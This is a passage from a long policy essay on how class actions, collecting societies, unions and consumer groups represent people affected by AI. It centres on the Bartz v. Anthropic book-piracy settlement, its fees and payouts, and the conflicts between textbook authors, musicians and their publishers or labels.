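The Supreme Court has made these clauses very hard to escape. *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) began with a couple who were charged $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. California law would have let them bring a class action despite their contract, but the Court ruled that federal arbitration law overrode the state law. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), it enforced a class waiver even though proving a single claim would cost more than the plaintiff could recover. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), it upheld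 similar waivers in employment contracts, so American data labellers can also lose the right to bring a class action.

Some lawyers respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. Arbitration clauses often make the company pay most of the fees, so each claim costs it money even if it wins. In February 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, with fees of about $9.5 million, or roughly $1,900 per courier. But the lawyers have to sign up each claimant individually, and many companies have since rewritten their clauses so that arbitrators hear such claims in batches.

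An arbitration clause binds only people who agreed to it. Attorneys general didn't, so they can still sue in court over harm to users. Authors whose books a developer took from a pirate site had no contract with the developer, so they aren't bound either. As a result, an AI company's paying customers can be less able to sue it as a group than people who have never dealt with it.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

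The three authors were the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. In June 2025 Alsup, the judge from the DoorDash case, ruled that training on their books was fair use but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). He also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them for training. The authors had lost on training, the most important issue for the future of AI, but they still had a strong claim over the pirated copies.

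Alsup certified the class in July. It included, in his words, "everyone who owns the specific copyright interest in play" (Publishers Weekly, 2025), so publishers could share the money. By late August the two sides had agreed on $1.5 billion. Alsup delayed his preliminary approval in September because he had questions about how authors and publishers would divide the payments. He later retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case and approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

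The class covers books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. These conditions reduced millions of downloaded files to a list of 482,460 works whose owners the administrator could look for. According to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the administrator gathered addresses from sources including writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and Amazon, and sent notices to 594,945 people. Notices for 99.5 per cent of the works did not come back as undeliverable.

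By 16 April 2026 owners had filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent, compared with around 10 per cent in a typical class action. The rate had been only 54 per cent on 19 March, 11 days before the deadline, when the lawyers asked for final approval, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The high rate shows that owners wanted the money, but it is weaker evidence that they liked the terms, because they could only get paid by filing a claim.

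Only 350 owners validly opted out on time, removing 1,802 works from the settlement. An author who opts out gives up a fairly certain payment of about $3,127 a work. If she then sues with an even chance of winning and her lawyer takes 40 per cent of any winnings, she needs an award of more than $10,400 a work to do better on average. According to the order, the most common award in copyright cases is $750.

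Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, from a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. Two of them, the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew Jordi Castells, had missed the deadline. Castells never received a notice. Esquivel, who speaks Spanish, couldn't understand hers and then had a stroke. Martínez-Olguín let them opt out anyway, but she refused an entertainment lawyer who had received several mailings and waited until 30 June.

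The release covers only what Anthropic did with the listed books before 25 August 2025, so owners of other books keep their claims. It doesn't cover model outputs, so a class member can still sue if Claude reproduces a chapter of her novel. She can also sue if Anthropic pirates her next book.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It doesn't have to destroy any models. It told the court that it hadn't trained any of its commercially released language models on the two libraries. If so, it loses little by deleting the files, especially since it can buy the same books and scan them.

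### What the objectors wanted

The court received 54 objections or comments. Besides money, some class members asked for a licensing scheme for future use, credit for sources in Claude's answers, the deletion of AI models, or an end to training on scanned books. These requests are among the few attempts by members of a large group to bargain in open court over an AI company's future conduct.

Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections. She held that such requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Alsup's earlier ruling had also left the objectors with little bargaining power. If a developer can train on a lawfully bought book without permission, a court has no obvious reason to make it take out a licence or delete the resulting model. A judge reviewing a settlement also can't add terms, so the most the objectors could have achieved was to get it rejected.

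Other objectors said $1.5 billion was too little because it was about 2 per cent of the maximum damages. The judge replied that the class could lose at trial and get nothing. Even if the class won, the award might not stand, because courts have suggested that multibillion-dollar statutory damages might violate the company's right to due process. The $1.5 billion is about $3,109 for each listed work. If Anthropic had an even chance of losing, a trial would have offered the class more on average only if the award exceeded $6,218 per work, before costs.

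That is a reasonable defence of the amount, but it doesn't address the concerns of authors who think the harm lies elsewhere. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some saw the payment as small compensation for the continuing threat from generative AI. The payment was for piracy, and no plausible settlement of that claim could have compensated a novelist for losing readers to AI-written books.

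Authors Alliance, a non-profit that promotes wide access to authors' work, reports in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* that each objector had only a couple of minutes at the hearing in May, although the written order deals with their arguments at greater length. Authors Alliance thinks the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, who had no right to object but are free to sue for themselves.

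### What the lawyers and authors received

Class counsel, the firms Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, first asked for 20 per cent of the fund, or $300 million. They later reduced their request to 12.5 per cent, or $187.5 million. Courts in the Ninth Circuit often start from 25 per cent, but they may award less when a very large fund would give lawyers a windfall.

Martínez-Olguín thought $187.5 million would be a windfall. She instead started from the lodestar, which is the number of hours worked multiplied by the lawyers' hourly rates. They reported about 22,500 hours and expected to work another 11,900, at rates between $550 and $2,250. The total came to $27,082,963, so the $187.5 million request would have paid them 6.92 times their normal rates. She chose a multiplier of 3.75:

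$27,082,963 × 3.75 = $101,561,111

The multiplier pays lawyers for the risk of working for nothing. With a multiplier of 3.75, a firm that won about 27 per cent of such cases and earned nothing from the rest would average its normal rates across all of them. The fee is 6.8 per cent of the fund, or roughly $2,950 an hour by Authors Alliance's estimate. The court will hold back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for the payments to the class, and may cut the fee if they work fewer hours than they predicted.

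The authors' share depends on the other deductions too. The court allowed $2,635,197 in past expenses, reserved $18,220,000 for running the settlement and awarded $15,000 to each of the three named plaintiffs, who had asked for $50,000. In dollars, the amount left is

1,500,000,000 − 101,561,111 − 2,635,197 − 18,220,000 − 45,000 = 1,377,538,692

This comes to about $3,127 for each of the 440,490 claimed works, before interest. That is slightly more than the fund would provide for each listed work before deductions, because unclaimed shares go to the other claimants. If owners had claimed every work, the amount would have been about $2,855 a work. Cutting the fees from the original $300 million request added about $450 a work.

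For most books still under contract, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, receiving about $1,564 each. For educational books, the contract determines the split. An author who has recovered her rights can keep the full payment. Writer Beware calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 listed titles, stood to receive about $21 million. Wizards of the Coast owned about 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books outright but chose to pass its share to the writers, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026).

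Disagreements over these splits delayed some payments. In September the Authors Guild (2026), the largest American writers' organisation, reported that some publishers had mistakenly claimed 100 per cent and were correcting their forms. If claimants can't agree, Theodore Cheng, a neutral lawyer appointed by the court, decides the split, and they can't appeal his decision.

### Appeals and payments

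Two groups of lawyers whom the court had excluded from the fees appealed in August 2026. They had represented publishers and authors in the case but were not class counsel. Their appeals challenge only the part of the judgment on fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026).

A class member filed a third notice of appeal on 31 August, 12 days after the usual deadline. She objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. An appeal could have delayed everyone's money, but both sides agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect, provided no late appeal went ahead, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

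The first payments, of $2,203.56 a work, or about 70 per cent of the total, began to reach authors in the week of 23 November. They were made only for works whose claimants agreed on how to split the money. Anthropic had by then deposited $1.05 billion and still owed $450 million, Hershberger (2026) reported in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*.

The last deposit was originally due by September 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November brought the deadline forward to around 19 December. Authors would then receive full payment about 16 months after the agreement, which is fairly quick for a case of this size.

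### Why a court rejected the Google Books settlement

In 2005 authors and publishers sued Google for scanning millions of library books and showing short extracts in search results. Under the settlement they later negotiated, Google would pay $125 million and in return could go beyond extracts and sell access to whole out-of-print books, unless the copyright owners objected. The owners would get 63 per cent of the revenue through a new registry run by authors and publishers.

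Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in 2011. The lawsuit was about Google scanning books and showing extracts, but the settlement would have set up what he called a "forward-looking business arrangement". Copyright owners who never responded would have licensed their books to Google for future uses. Google would also have gained an advantage over its competitors in selling books whose owners nobody could find. Chin thought Congress should decide what happened to those books, and said that an opt-in settlement would answer many of the objections.

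The plan closely resembled an extended collective licence with a collecting society. The Nordic countries had created such licences by statute, but Google and the plaintiffs tried to create one through a private settlement.

After rejecting the settlement, Chin ruled in 2013 that Google's scanning was fair use. An appeals court agreed in 2015, so authors who might have received a share of sales for decades got nothing.

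The Anthropic settlement releases only past claims, so it avoids the problem that caused Google's to fail. According to the order, it also pays about ten times the most Google offered per book. But a class action limited to past claims cannot work like a collecting society. Anthropic gets no licence for next year's books, and it owes the class no royalty on what it earns from Claude.

A class action can still affect what a company does next. Rule 23 allows a class to seek an injunction, but the underlying law has to support one. The parties could also include in a settlement a licence that owners join voluntarily, as Chin suggested. A company that remains open to new claims also has to consider the next lawsuit. That threat is probably enough to keep developers away from pirate libraries, but it gives them less reason to pay for training on books they buy, at least while judges keep treating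 this as fair use.

### Shares in Clearview AI

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet to build a search engine that it sells mainly to police. People in the photographs sued under several laws, including an Illinois statute that allows damages of $1,000 or $5,000 for a violation involving biometric data such as a face scan. Clearview had too little money to pay the class a meaningful sum in cash.

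In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the class a 23 per cent stake in Clearview. At the $225 million valuation used in the negotiations, the stake was worth $51.75 million. The class gets paid if Clearview goes public or someone buys it. A court-appointed official can also sell the stake, or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue from the approval date up to September 2027.

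Unlike Anthropic's payment, the stake in Clearview ties the class to the company's future, but it also means that people who sued because they didn't want to be in the database would gain from its wider use. If Clearview sold its service to twice as many police forces and its value doubled, the stake would be worth $103.5 million. The stake doesn't give the class any say over who can search for their faces.

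Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the settlement didn't restrict what Clearview could do, but the judge approved it. An earlier lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups secured a nationwide ban in 2022 on Clearview selling access to its face database to most private companies, but no payment for the people in it.

### The other copyright cases

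The authors' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026. A federal judge in New York is handling them together with cases from news publishers, including *The New York Times*. The proposed class includes novelists such as John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. The court has not decided whether training is fair use. If OpenAI wins on that question, the authors might still have a claim over pirated copies, like the claim Anthropic settled.

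Thirteen authors suing Meta lost their claim over AI training in June 2025. Judge Vince Chhabria noted that his ruling affected only those 13, because he hadn't certified a class. Other authors can still sue Meta and present the evidence of market harm that he found missing. If he had certified a class first, the same weak evidence could have defeated the claims of every author in it. He also left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other people while downloading them.

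Google faces a proposed class action in California from writers and illustrators, who first sued in 2023. The group behind Scott Turow's case over Gemini has more money for experts and better records of who owns which book, because it includes publishers. But some of its members license books to AI companies and may want different terms from an author who objects to training altogether.

Some authors have chosen to pursue individual claims instead of a class action. In December 2025, John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and several other writers sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They think class settlements let developers dispose of valuable claims too cheaply. Their approach makes most sense for copyright owners whose lawyers will take the risk of losing.

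The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. They later added Runway, another developer of image models. In August 2024 the judge let their main copyright claims go ahead, but a trial is unlikely before 2027.

Artists will find it harder than authors to define a class. A book usually has an identification number and a publisher who knows where to find the author, while a picture online may have no name attached to it. Most artists also never register their work, so they can't claim statutory damages.

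Even so, damages for a small share of the pictures could threaten a company. If a developer trained on two billion images and one in a thousand had been registered in time, the class would cover two million works, and the minimum damages would be $1.5 billion. The artists' lawyers would still have to identify those works and find their owners.

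## Who is represented and who is left out

If a court certifies a class in the artists' lawsuit against Stability AI, the artists' lawyers will speak for many thousands of illustrators who never hired them. Unions, collecting societies and consumer associations also act for people who had little or no part in choosing them. Four tests help to judge how representative such a body is: whether the people it speaks for chose it (authorisation), whether they can remove it or make it answer for its decisions (accountability), what share of affected people it includes (coverage), and how far those people want the same thing (fit).

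In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that representing people means acting in their interest while staying responsive to them. She thought earlier accounts were incomplete because some required only that the group authorise its representative, and others only that the representative answer to the group at the end. Neither covered what a representative should do in between. A union leader who wins an election and faces another in three years is both authorised and accountable, but could still ignore the members until the next vote.

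Nobody elected noyb or the lawyers in a class action, so another theorist, Michael Saward, is more useful for judging them. *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a claim to speak for a group, which the group may accept or reject. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented Africans with no voice and admitted they hadn't asked him to. In Saward's view, an unelected representative gains legitimacy if the people concerned know about the claim, can dispute it and mostly don't. Few AI intermediaries meet that standard. For example, a Facebook user in Cologne who has never heard of the consumer centre hasn't accepted or rejected its claim.

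### Who votes, and who can remove the representative

Collecting societies hold elections, but their members don't have equal votes. GEMA had 103,094 members in 2025, according to its *Year 2025*. Full members vote at the annual assembly. Associate members meet separately and elect delegates, who may also attend the full members' meetings, according to GEMA's *Einladung Mitgliederversammlung 2026*. Full membership depends partly on earnings, and GEMA has required songwriters to earn €30,000 from it over five years. Around 2010, about 5 per cent of members had full status, and they received roughly two-thirds of the money GEMA paid its members.

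GEMA's rules have provided for 64 delegates to represent associate members. If full members are still about 5 per cent of the total, there are some 98,000 associate members, or about 1,500 for each delegate. Giving more votes to people who earn their living from music is defensible, since they have the most to lose from a bad tariff. This weighting makes less sense for AI, because recordings that are rarely played on the radio may still be very useful for training a model.

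GEMA's members can challenge its board. GEMA reviews a draft motion in advance if at least 20 full members or delegates have signed it. In 2026 some members tried to take the board's reform of cultural funding off the agenda. They argued in *Hauptantrag auf Absetzung des Antrags von Aufsichtsrat und Vorstand* that GEMA's published examples didn't let them calculate what the reform would cost them. Members voting on an AI licence could have the same problem, because they would depend on the board for figures about the deal.

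In Austria, the music society AKM needs a tenth of its full members present or represented to hold a valid vote, according to AKM's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026). Since most decisions take a simple majority of the votes cast, just over 5 per cent of full members can be enough to pass one. Other royalty recipients have a say through delegates on some matters, including the terms of the contracts under which AKM manages rights. GEMA got its AI mandate by changing a contract of that kind.

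American union members have more control over their representatives. Under a 1959 federal law, local unions must elect their officers by secret ballot at least every three years. Workers can also vote to remove the union if 30 per cent of the bargaining unit asks for a ballot, though a contract can block this for up to three years. Members usually vote on contracts too. In 2024 Boeing's machinists voted by about 95 per cent to reject a contract their leaders had recommended, and went on strike. The 19.3 per cent turnout in the vote on SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract is much weaker evidence of support, but the members who didn't vote could have rejected the contract.

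Data cooperatives are highly accountable to their members because each member has one vote, but they represent very few people. Driver's Seat, for example, had ten members. The beneficiaries of a legal data trust could sue their trustees for disloyalty, but they could vote them out only if the trust's terms provided for elections.

Consumers don't choose the associations that sue on their behalf and can't remove them. The members of vzbv, the German federation that brought the case about Facebook games, are consumer centres and other organisations, not individual consumers. noyb has roughly 5,000 supporting members, while its calculation of Meta's liability covers 400 million European users. Governments check that approved associations still qualify, but this makes the associations accountable to the state, not to consumers. Most US states elect their attorneys general, although few people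 vote based on a candidate's views on chatbots.

Class members who dislike their lawyers can object or opt out, but they can't replace them.

### Coverage without consent

An organisation can bargain for many people without asking them. In 2024, 9.9 per cent of American employees belonged to a union, while 11.1 per cent had one bargaining for them. The gap is much wider in France, where about one employee in ten is a union member but collective agreements cover nearly all employees, largely because the government extends agreements to whole industries.

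Claims rates give some evidence of how many people a class action reaches. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a Federal Trade Commission study of 149 settlements, reports a median claims rate of 9 per cent in settlements that required people to file a claim. The average weighted by number of notices was 4 per cent, because settlements with more notices tended to have lower claims rates. At that rate, 96 of every 100 people who receive a notice get no money, but they still lose the right to sue over the same conduct unless they opt out.

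The Anthropic settlement's far higher rate, 91.3 per cent, applies only to the 482,460 works on its list. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated files, so the number of works on the list equalled less than 7 per cent of the number of files. Because many files were duplicates, the settlement covered a larger share of the books than of the files, but it still left out a great many authors.

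### What the law requires

Anyone who brings a lawsuit that binds other people must represent them adequately. The rule goes back to *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). White homeowners in Chicago had won a court case upholding an agreement that barred Black people from living in the area. When Carl Hansberry, a Black businessman, bought a house there, his opponents argued that the earlier case bound all owners in the area. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people who wanted to enforce the agreement could not represent owners who wanted to resist it.

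*Amchem v. Windsor* (1997) applied the rule to people who broadly wanted the same thing. A proposed settlement covered both people who were ill from asbestos and people who had breathed it but were still healthy. The sick wanted generous payments at once, while the healthy needed a fund that would last for decades and keep up with inflation. The Supreme Court rejected the class, partly because nobody had represented the two groups separately when their lawyers divided the money. Judges can avoid this problem by creating subclasses with their own lawyers.

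A dispute over freelance articles in electronic databases is a closer precedent for AI. Its settlement capped total payments at $18 million. If claims exceeded the cap, payments would be cut first for writers who hadn't registered their copyrights, who held the great majority of the claims. A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in *In re Literary Works in Electronic Databases* (2011) because these writers needed their own lawyers.

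These cases show that judges enforce the rule, but it works better against an unfair division of money than against a disagreement about aims. Authors Alliance, library associations and digital rights groups supported Anthropic's request to appeal the certification of the authors' class (Authors Alliance, *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2025). Some authors want readers, or AI models, to have wider access to their books. A subclass can secure them a fair share of the payment, but it can't turn a piracy lawsuit into a case for wider access.

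The Supreme Court created American unions' duty of fair representation in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), after a union that excluded Black railway firemen negotiated a contract designed to push them out of their jobs. A union breaks the duty only if its conduct is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith, and the Court later allowed unions a "wide range of reasonableness" in negotiations. The duty therefore protects workers well from a hostile union but does very little for them if their union negotiates a weak deal. A young actor who sued SAG-AFTRA for not holding out for the Tilly Tax would almost certainly lose.

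For extended licences, EU law requires a collecting society to be "sufficiently representative" of the owners of the works and rights concerned, but sets no percentage. Germany presumes that a society qualifies if it is the only one with official permission to manage those rights. The EU test depends on how many owners have given the society their rights, not on whether they approve of its AI licence. French labour law is stricter, requiring a union to win at least 10 per cent of the votes in a workplace's staff elections before it can negotiate there.

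### Textbook authors who want their own lawyers

Six textbook authors and one author's company are testing the rules on subclasses. The lead plaintiff, Michael Sullivan, has written more than 120 mathematics textbooks and editions. The group sued Meta in July 2026 and OpenAI in August. In September it asked to join the older class action against Google and to lead a subclass of textbook authors.

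Textbook authors argue that AI threatens their market differently from that of novelists. Someone who wants a book by a particular novelist is unlikely to accept an imitation. But textbook buyers usually don't choose the book, because an instructor assigns it and the student or school pays. *U.S. Textbook Authors Sue OpenAI for Copyright Infringement* (Albanese, 2026) describes a complaint arguing that these buyers have a strong reason to accept a free or "good enough" substitute from a chatbot. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which textbook authors filed against Meta, adds that proving this harm takes evidence about how schools adopt textbooks and how often publishers revise them. Lawyers for novelists might not collect that evidence, which matters because market harm could decide whether training is fair use.

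The authors also have a conflict with their publishers over money. They signed over their publishing rights in return for royalties, so they would normally have to share any award. The Anthropic settlement's default equal split didn't cover textbooks, so textbook authors had to work out their share from their contracts.

In December 2025 the publisher Sage emailed its authors suggesting they claim 10 per cent, the same rate as their royalty on sales. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA) objected in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Intervene and for Curative Communication* (2025). It argued that sales royalties are low because the publisher pays for printing and marketing, and that Sage had no such costs here. Publishing contracts often split licensing income equally between author and publisher. On a payment of $3,127, a 10 per cent share is $313 and half is $1,564. If an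 author found the offer too small to bother with and filed no claim, the publisher could receive the whole payment.

According to TAA (2026), Sage agreed to send a correction and the settlement administrator promised to contact authors who had already filed. TAA then withdrew its motion. The court's process therefore worked, but only after an association with its own lawyers noticed the email. TAA estimated that the rules for educational books affected about a quarter of the class.

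The Anthropic class had no subclasses. Its lawyers proposed separate "coordination counsel" for authors and for publishers, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) treated this as another attempt to bring in firms it had already rejected. Instead, a working group that included TAA helped design the claims process.

Both sides in the Google case oppose a textbook subclass under separate leadership. The lawyers leading the case don't mind the textbook authors filing their own complaint, but argue that these authors already belong to the proposed class of book owners and have shown no conflict. They suggest waiting until 60 days after the judge rules on certification. Google calls the request "too little, too late", according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). Google also argues that the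 differences between textbooks and other books support its position that ownership, licensing and damages need separate proof for each work. When the textbook authors show that they need a subclass, they therefore also help Google argue that there should be no class at all. A hearing is due on 6 January 2027.

The same authors have asked to lead a subclass against Meta. Five publishers with their own case against Meta, including Cengage and McGraw Hill, reply that authors and publishers "rise or fall together" in proving infringement, and that any conflict over money is speculative until there is money to divide (PayAuthors, *Publishers suing Meta oppose textbook authors' bid*, 2026). The authors suing in *Kadrey v. Meta* also oppose the request, citing the Anthropic settlement as proof that authors and publishers can share a class (PayAuthors, *Kadrey authors also oppose textbook authors'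 bid*, 2026). In October, Judge Chhabria refused to postpone the arguments but did not decide the request itself.

The publishers are right that both groups need the same evidence that Meta copied the books, but their point about money is weaker. Lawyers negotiate how to divide a settlement before anyone has paid it, and *Amchem* required separate representation at that stage. Sage's email also shows a real conflict, and TAA's motion cites textbook authors' earlier royalty lawsuits against Cengage, McGraw Hill and Pearson.

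Waiting until 60 days after certification could also be too late, because Anthropic and the authors reached their deal only about six weeks after Alsup certified the class. A judge who doesn't want to reorganise the lawyers now could appoint someone to speak for textbook authors as soon as settlement talks begin. The textbook authors' lawyers have an interest in leading a subclass, since it could earn them fees, but the conflict between authors and publishers is still real.

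### Musicians and their labels

Musicians have a similar dispute with the companies that license their work. On 22 June 2026, organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published a letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026). They complained that major labels and publishers were writing to artists to say that AI deals would include them by default. New contracts also included AI clauses as a standard condition. Billboard reported that these clauses had appeared particularly in Germany and France, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* (2026).

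The groups want companies to get an artist's consent for each kind of AI use, and not to make consent a condition of signing a contract. They also want to know how the artist, the label and the AI company will divide the revenue, how long permission lasts and how an artist can withdraw it.

The major music companies have promised to ask artists before cloning their voices and songwriters before allowing AI remixes, but they don't seek general consent before licensing music for training. Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) reports that the IFPI, the labels' international trade body, responded to the letter by criticising AI companies and calling for unity, but didn't address how labels treat their own artists.

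A label can say that its artists authorised it to act for them when they signed, but a singer who signed in 1995 was not thinking about music generators, and she can't dismiss the label before her contract ends. The groups say that artists remain the main holders of many of the rights at stake, including rights over their image and personality. That argument is strongest for a copy of a singer's voice and weaker for training on a recording, because the label often owns the recording outright.

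Requiring each artist's consent can also reduce what the artists who agree are paid. Suppose a developer would pay a label's 1,000 artists $2,000 each for a complete catalogue, but only $1,000 each if 200 of them refused. The other 800 would lose $800,000 in total. A label could reasonably mention this loss when it asks for consent, but the loss doesn't justify including artists by default, since the 200 may care more about refusing than about $2,000.

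The European Music Managers Alliance, which organised the letter, also claims to represent artists. Managers usually take a percentage of what an artist earns, so they share the artists' interest in higher payments, but they may be more willing than some artists to accept an AI deal that pays well.

### People with no representative

Many people have no intermediary because they lack the legal right, job or account that would qualify them for one. An American must register a copyright before suing over it, and most people who write blogs, forum posts or product reviews never do. The *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* against Google relies on authors and artists with registered works. Someone who wrote 5,000 helpful answers on a programming forum may have contributed more to a coding model than a novelist did, but she is paid by no collecting society and is unlikely to be included in a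 class action.

Unions bargain for people in a particular job, so they can't do much for a graduate who can't get hired as a junior illustrator because studios use an AI system for that work. Freelancers are often outside the bargaining unit too. Job applicants rejected by an algorithm aren't the software company's customers, so most consumer law doesn't help them, though they may have claims over discrimination or the use of their data.

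People without an account can be worse off than users. A man who has never joined Facebook may appear in his cousin's public photos and posts, which he can't make private and may not know about. European data protection law still covers him, so a group such as noyb could act for him, but he has no easy way to find out that he needs help.

People can also be left out because of where they live. Foreign authors can sue in the United States without registering their copyrights there, but they can't claim statutory damages unless they register. A Polish novelist whose publisher never registered her book in the United States wasn't part of the Anthropic settlement, even if Anthropic had downloaded it. Dutch class actions include only Dutch residents by default, and American state attorneys general act for people in their own states.

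AI outputs can also harm people in ways too varied to combine into a collective claim. ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as a murderer, and there was no group of people harmed by the same false story for him to join. From 9 December 2026, a new EU product liability directive will cover defective software that injures people or causes medically recognised psychological harm, and consumer associations will be able to bring representative actions under it. But it doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy, which are among the more likely harms from a chatbot or a recruitment system.

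### Is poor representation better than none?

Defenders of these institutions can reply that an imperfect representative is better than none, and for many authors that is true. Even the 10 per cent share that Sage proposed would have given a textbook author about $313, whereas suing Anthropic on her own would have cost her far more than she was likely to win.

It is fairer to compare a bargain with a better arrangement the group could have afforded than with no bargain at all, because almost any bargain looks good compared with none. If a quarter of the works in the Anthropic settlement were educational books, that would be about 120,000 books. If every publisher and author had adopted Sage's split for them instead of an equal one, authors would have lost about $150 million to publishers. There is no evidence that this happened, but with so much at stake, even spending $10 million on separate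 lawyers could have been worthwhile for the authors.

Some representatives can give away other people's rights. Meta's users kept their claims when the consumer centre lost its urgent case in Cologne, but members of a class action who do nothing lose theirs when it settles. Most of these members would never have sued, so they usually lose little money. The loss can be greater for people who want a different outcome, such as a songwriter who opposes all AI training but falls under an extended licence.

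The defence therefore works best when people agree on the goal and disagree mainly about the amount, and when they give up only the claims the settlement pays for. The Anthropic settlement meets the second condition fairly well, since it leaves authors free to sue over outputs and future piracy. People who disagree can protect themselves by opting out, but only if they receive the notice in time, which Jordi Castells did not.

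## How intermediaries are captured

A representative can know what a group wants and still do something else out of self-interest. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. An agent, such as a lawyer or a union official, acts for principals who have different interests and can't easily check the agent's work. Capture happens when the agent's other interests determine the outcome.

It doesn't require a bribe. Take lawyers who represent a class for 25 per cent of whatever they recover. After they have done $5 million of work, the company offers $100 million. If they refuse and carry on, they expect to recover $140 million at a total cost of $20 million. Their profit is

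settle now: 0.25 × $100 million − $5 million = $20 million

continue: 0.25 × $140 million − $20 million = $15 million

The class would get $75 million if the lawyers settled and $105 million on average if they continued the case. But the lawyers do better by settling, because they would pay all the extra cost of continuing and receive only a quarter of the extra money.

A percentage fee that rises with the recovery can change their choice. Another $15 million of work brings in another $40 million, so the lawyers will continue if they get more than 37.5 per cent of the extra $40 million. At 25 per cent of the first $100 million and 40 per cent of the rest, they would earn $41 million and make a profit of $21 million. The class would get $99 million, $24 million more than from the early settlement.

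Courts often lower the percentage for very large funds instead. If the lawyers got only 15 per cent of anything above $100 million, their profit from continuing would drop to $11 million. But a rising percentage can tempt lawyers to gamble. Suppose a trial would cost them only $2 million more and had an even chance of producing $180 million or nothing. At the 40 per cent rate, the lawyers would expect a profit of $21.5 million and go to trial, while the class would give up a certain $75 million for an expected $61.5 million.

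Judge Lewis Kaplan tried an extreme version in 2000, in a price-fixing case against the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's. Each law firm bid for the case by naming the sum that the class would receive before the firm earned anything, and the winner would get a quarter of any money above that sum. The winning firm bid $405 million, settled for $512 million and earned $26.75 million, about 5 per cent of the settlement. Nobody knows what other lawyers would have won, but the class got a large settlement without paying a high fee.

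### Lawyers who compete to settle

Competition between lawyers can make the problem worse. When several firms file overlapping class actions, the defendant can negotiate with whichever firm will accept the least. A court-approved settlement then ends the claims in the other firms' suits. In *Class Wars* (1995), the law professor John Coffee called this a "reverse auction" because the bids go down.

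Suppose three law firms have each filed a class action over the same conduct, and the claims are worth $100 million. The company offers the first firm a $30 million settlement, of which the firm would keep $7.5 million as its fee. If the firm refuses, one of the others may accept, and the first firm will earn nothing. It can honestly believe that $30 million is better for the class than whatever its rivals would take.

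*Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank* (2002) is a well-known example. A proposed $25 million settlement covered about 17 million people who had taken out loans against their tax refunds, or less than $1.50 each. It would also have ended other lawsuits, including one that looked considerably stronger. The appeals court threw out the approval in an opinion by Richard Posner because the trial judge hadn't looked hard enough at suspicious circumstances, though it didn't find that the lawyers had colluded. The case continued with a new named plaintiff and became the small-loans case in which Posner later defended class actions.

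Milberg Weiss, once the leading American firm for shareholder class actions, secretly paid people to act as named plaintiffs, who are supposed to supervise the lawyers on behalf of the class. Several partners pleaded guilty, and in 2008 the firm agreed to pay $75 million to settle the criminal case against it.

The AI copyright cases meet some of the conditions for a reverse auction, in which a defendant settles with whichever law firm will accept the least, because different firms have filed overlapping claims against Google, Meta and OpenAI. Putting related cases before one judge, as the federal courts did with the New York cases against OpenAI, makes it harder for a company to choose which firm it settles with.

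### Managers and powerful members

Collecting societies have a different weakness, because the people who control the rules for dividing the money may also receive it. In June 2017 Spanish police searched the offices of SGAE, the country's main music society, and arrested 18 people over a suspected scheme called "the Wheel". Investigators believed that composers and television employees had registered slightly altered versions of old tunes, which stations played in the middle of the night, sometimes almost inaudibly. They estimated the royalties at around €100 million.

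The scheme depended on a rule that gave too little weight to audience size. If a broadcaster pays €10 million and the society divides it by minutes of music, night-time music that makes up 60 per cent of the minutes earns €6 million even if hardly anyone is watching. SGAE also gave more votes to members who earned more, so composers who profited from night-time television gained influence over the distribution rule.

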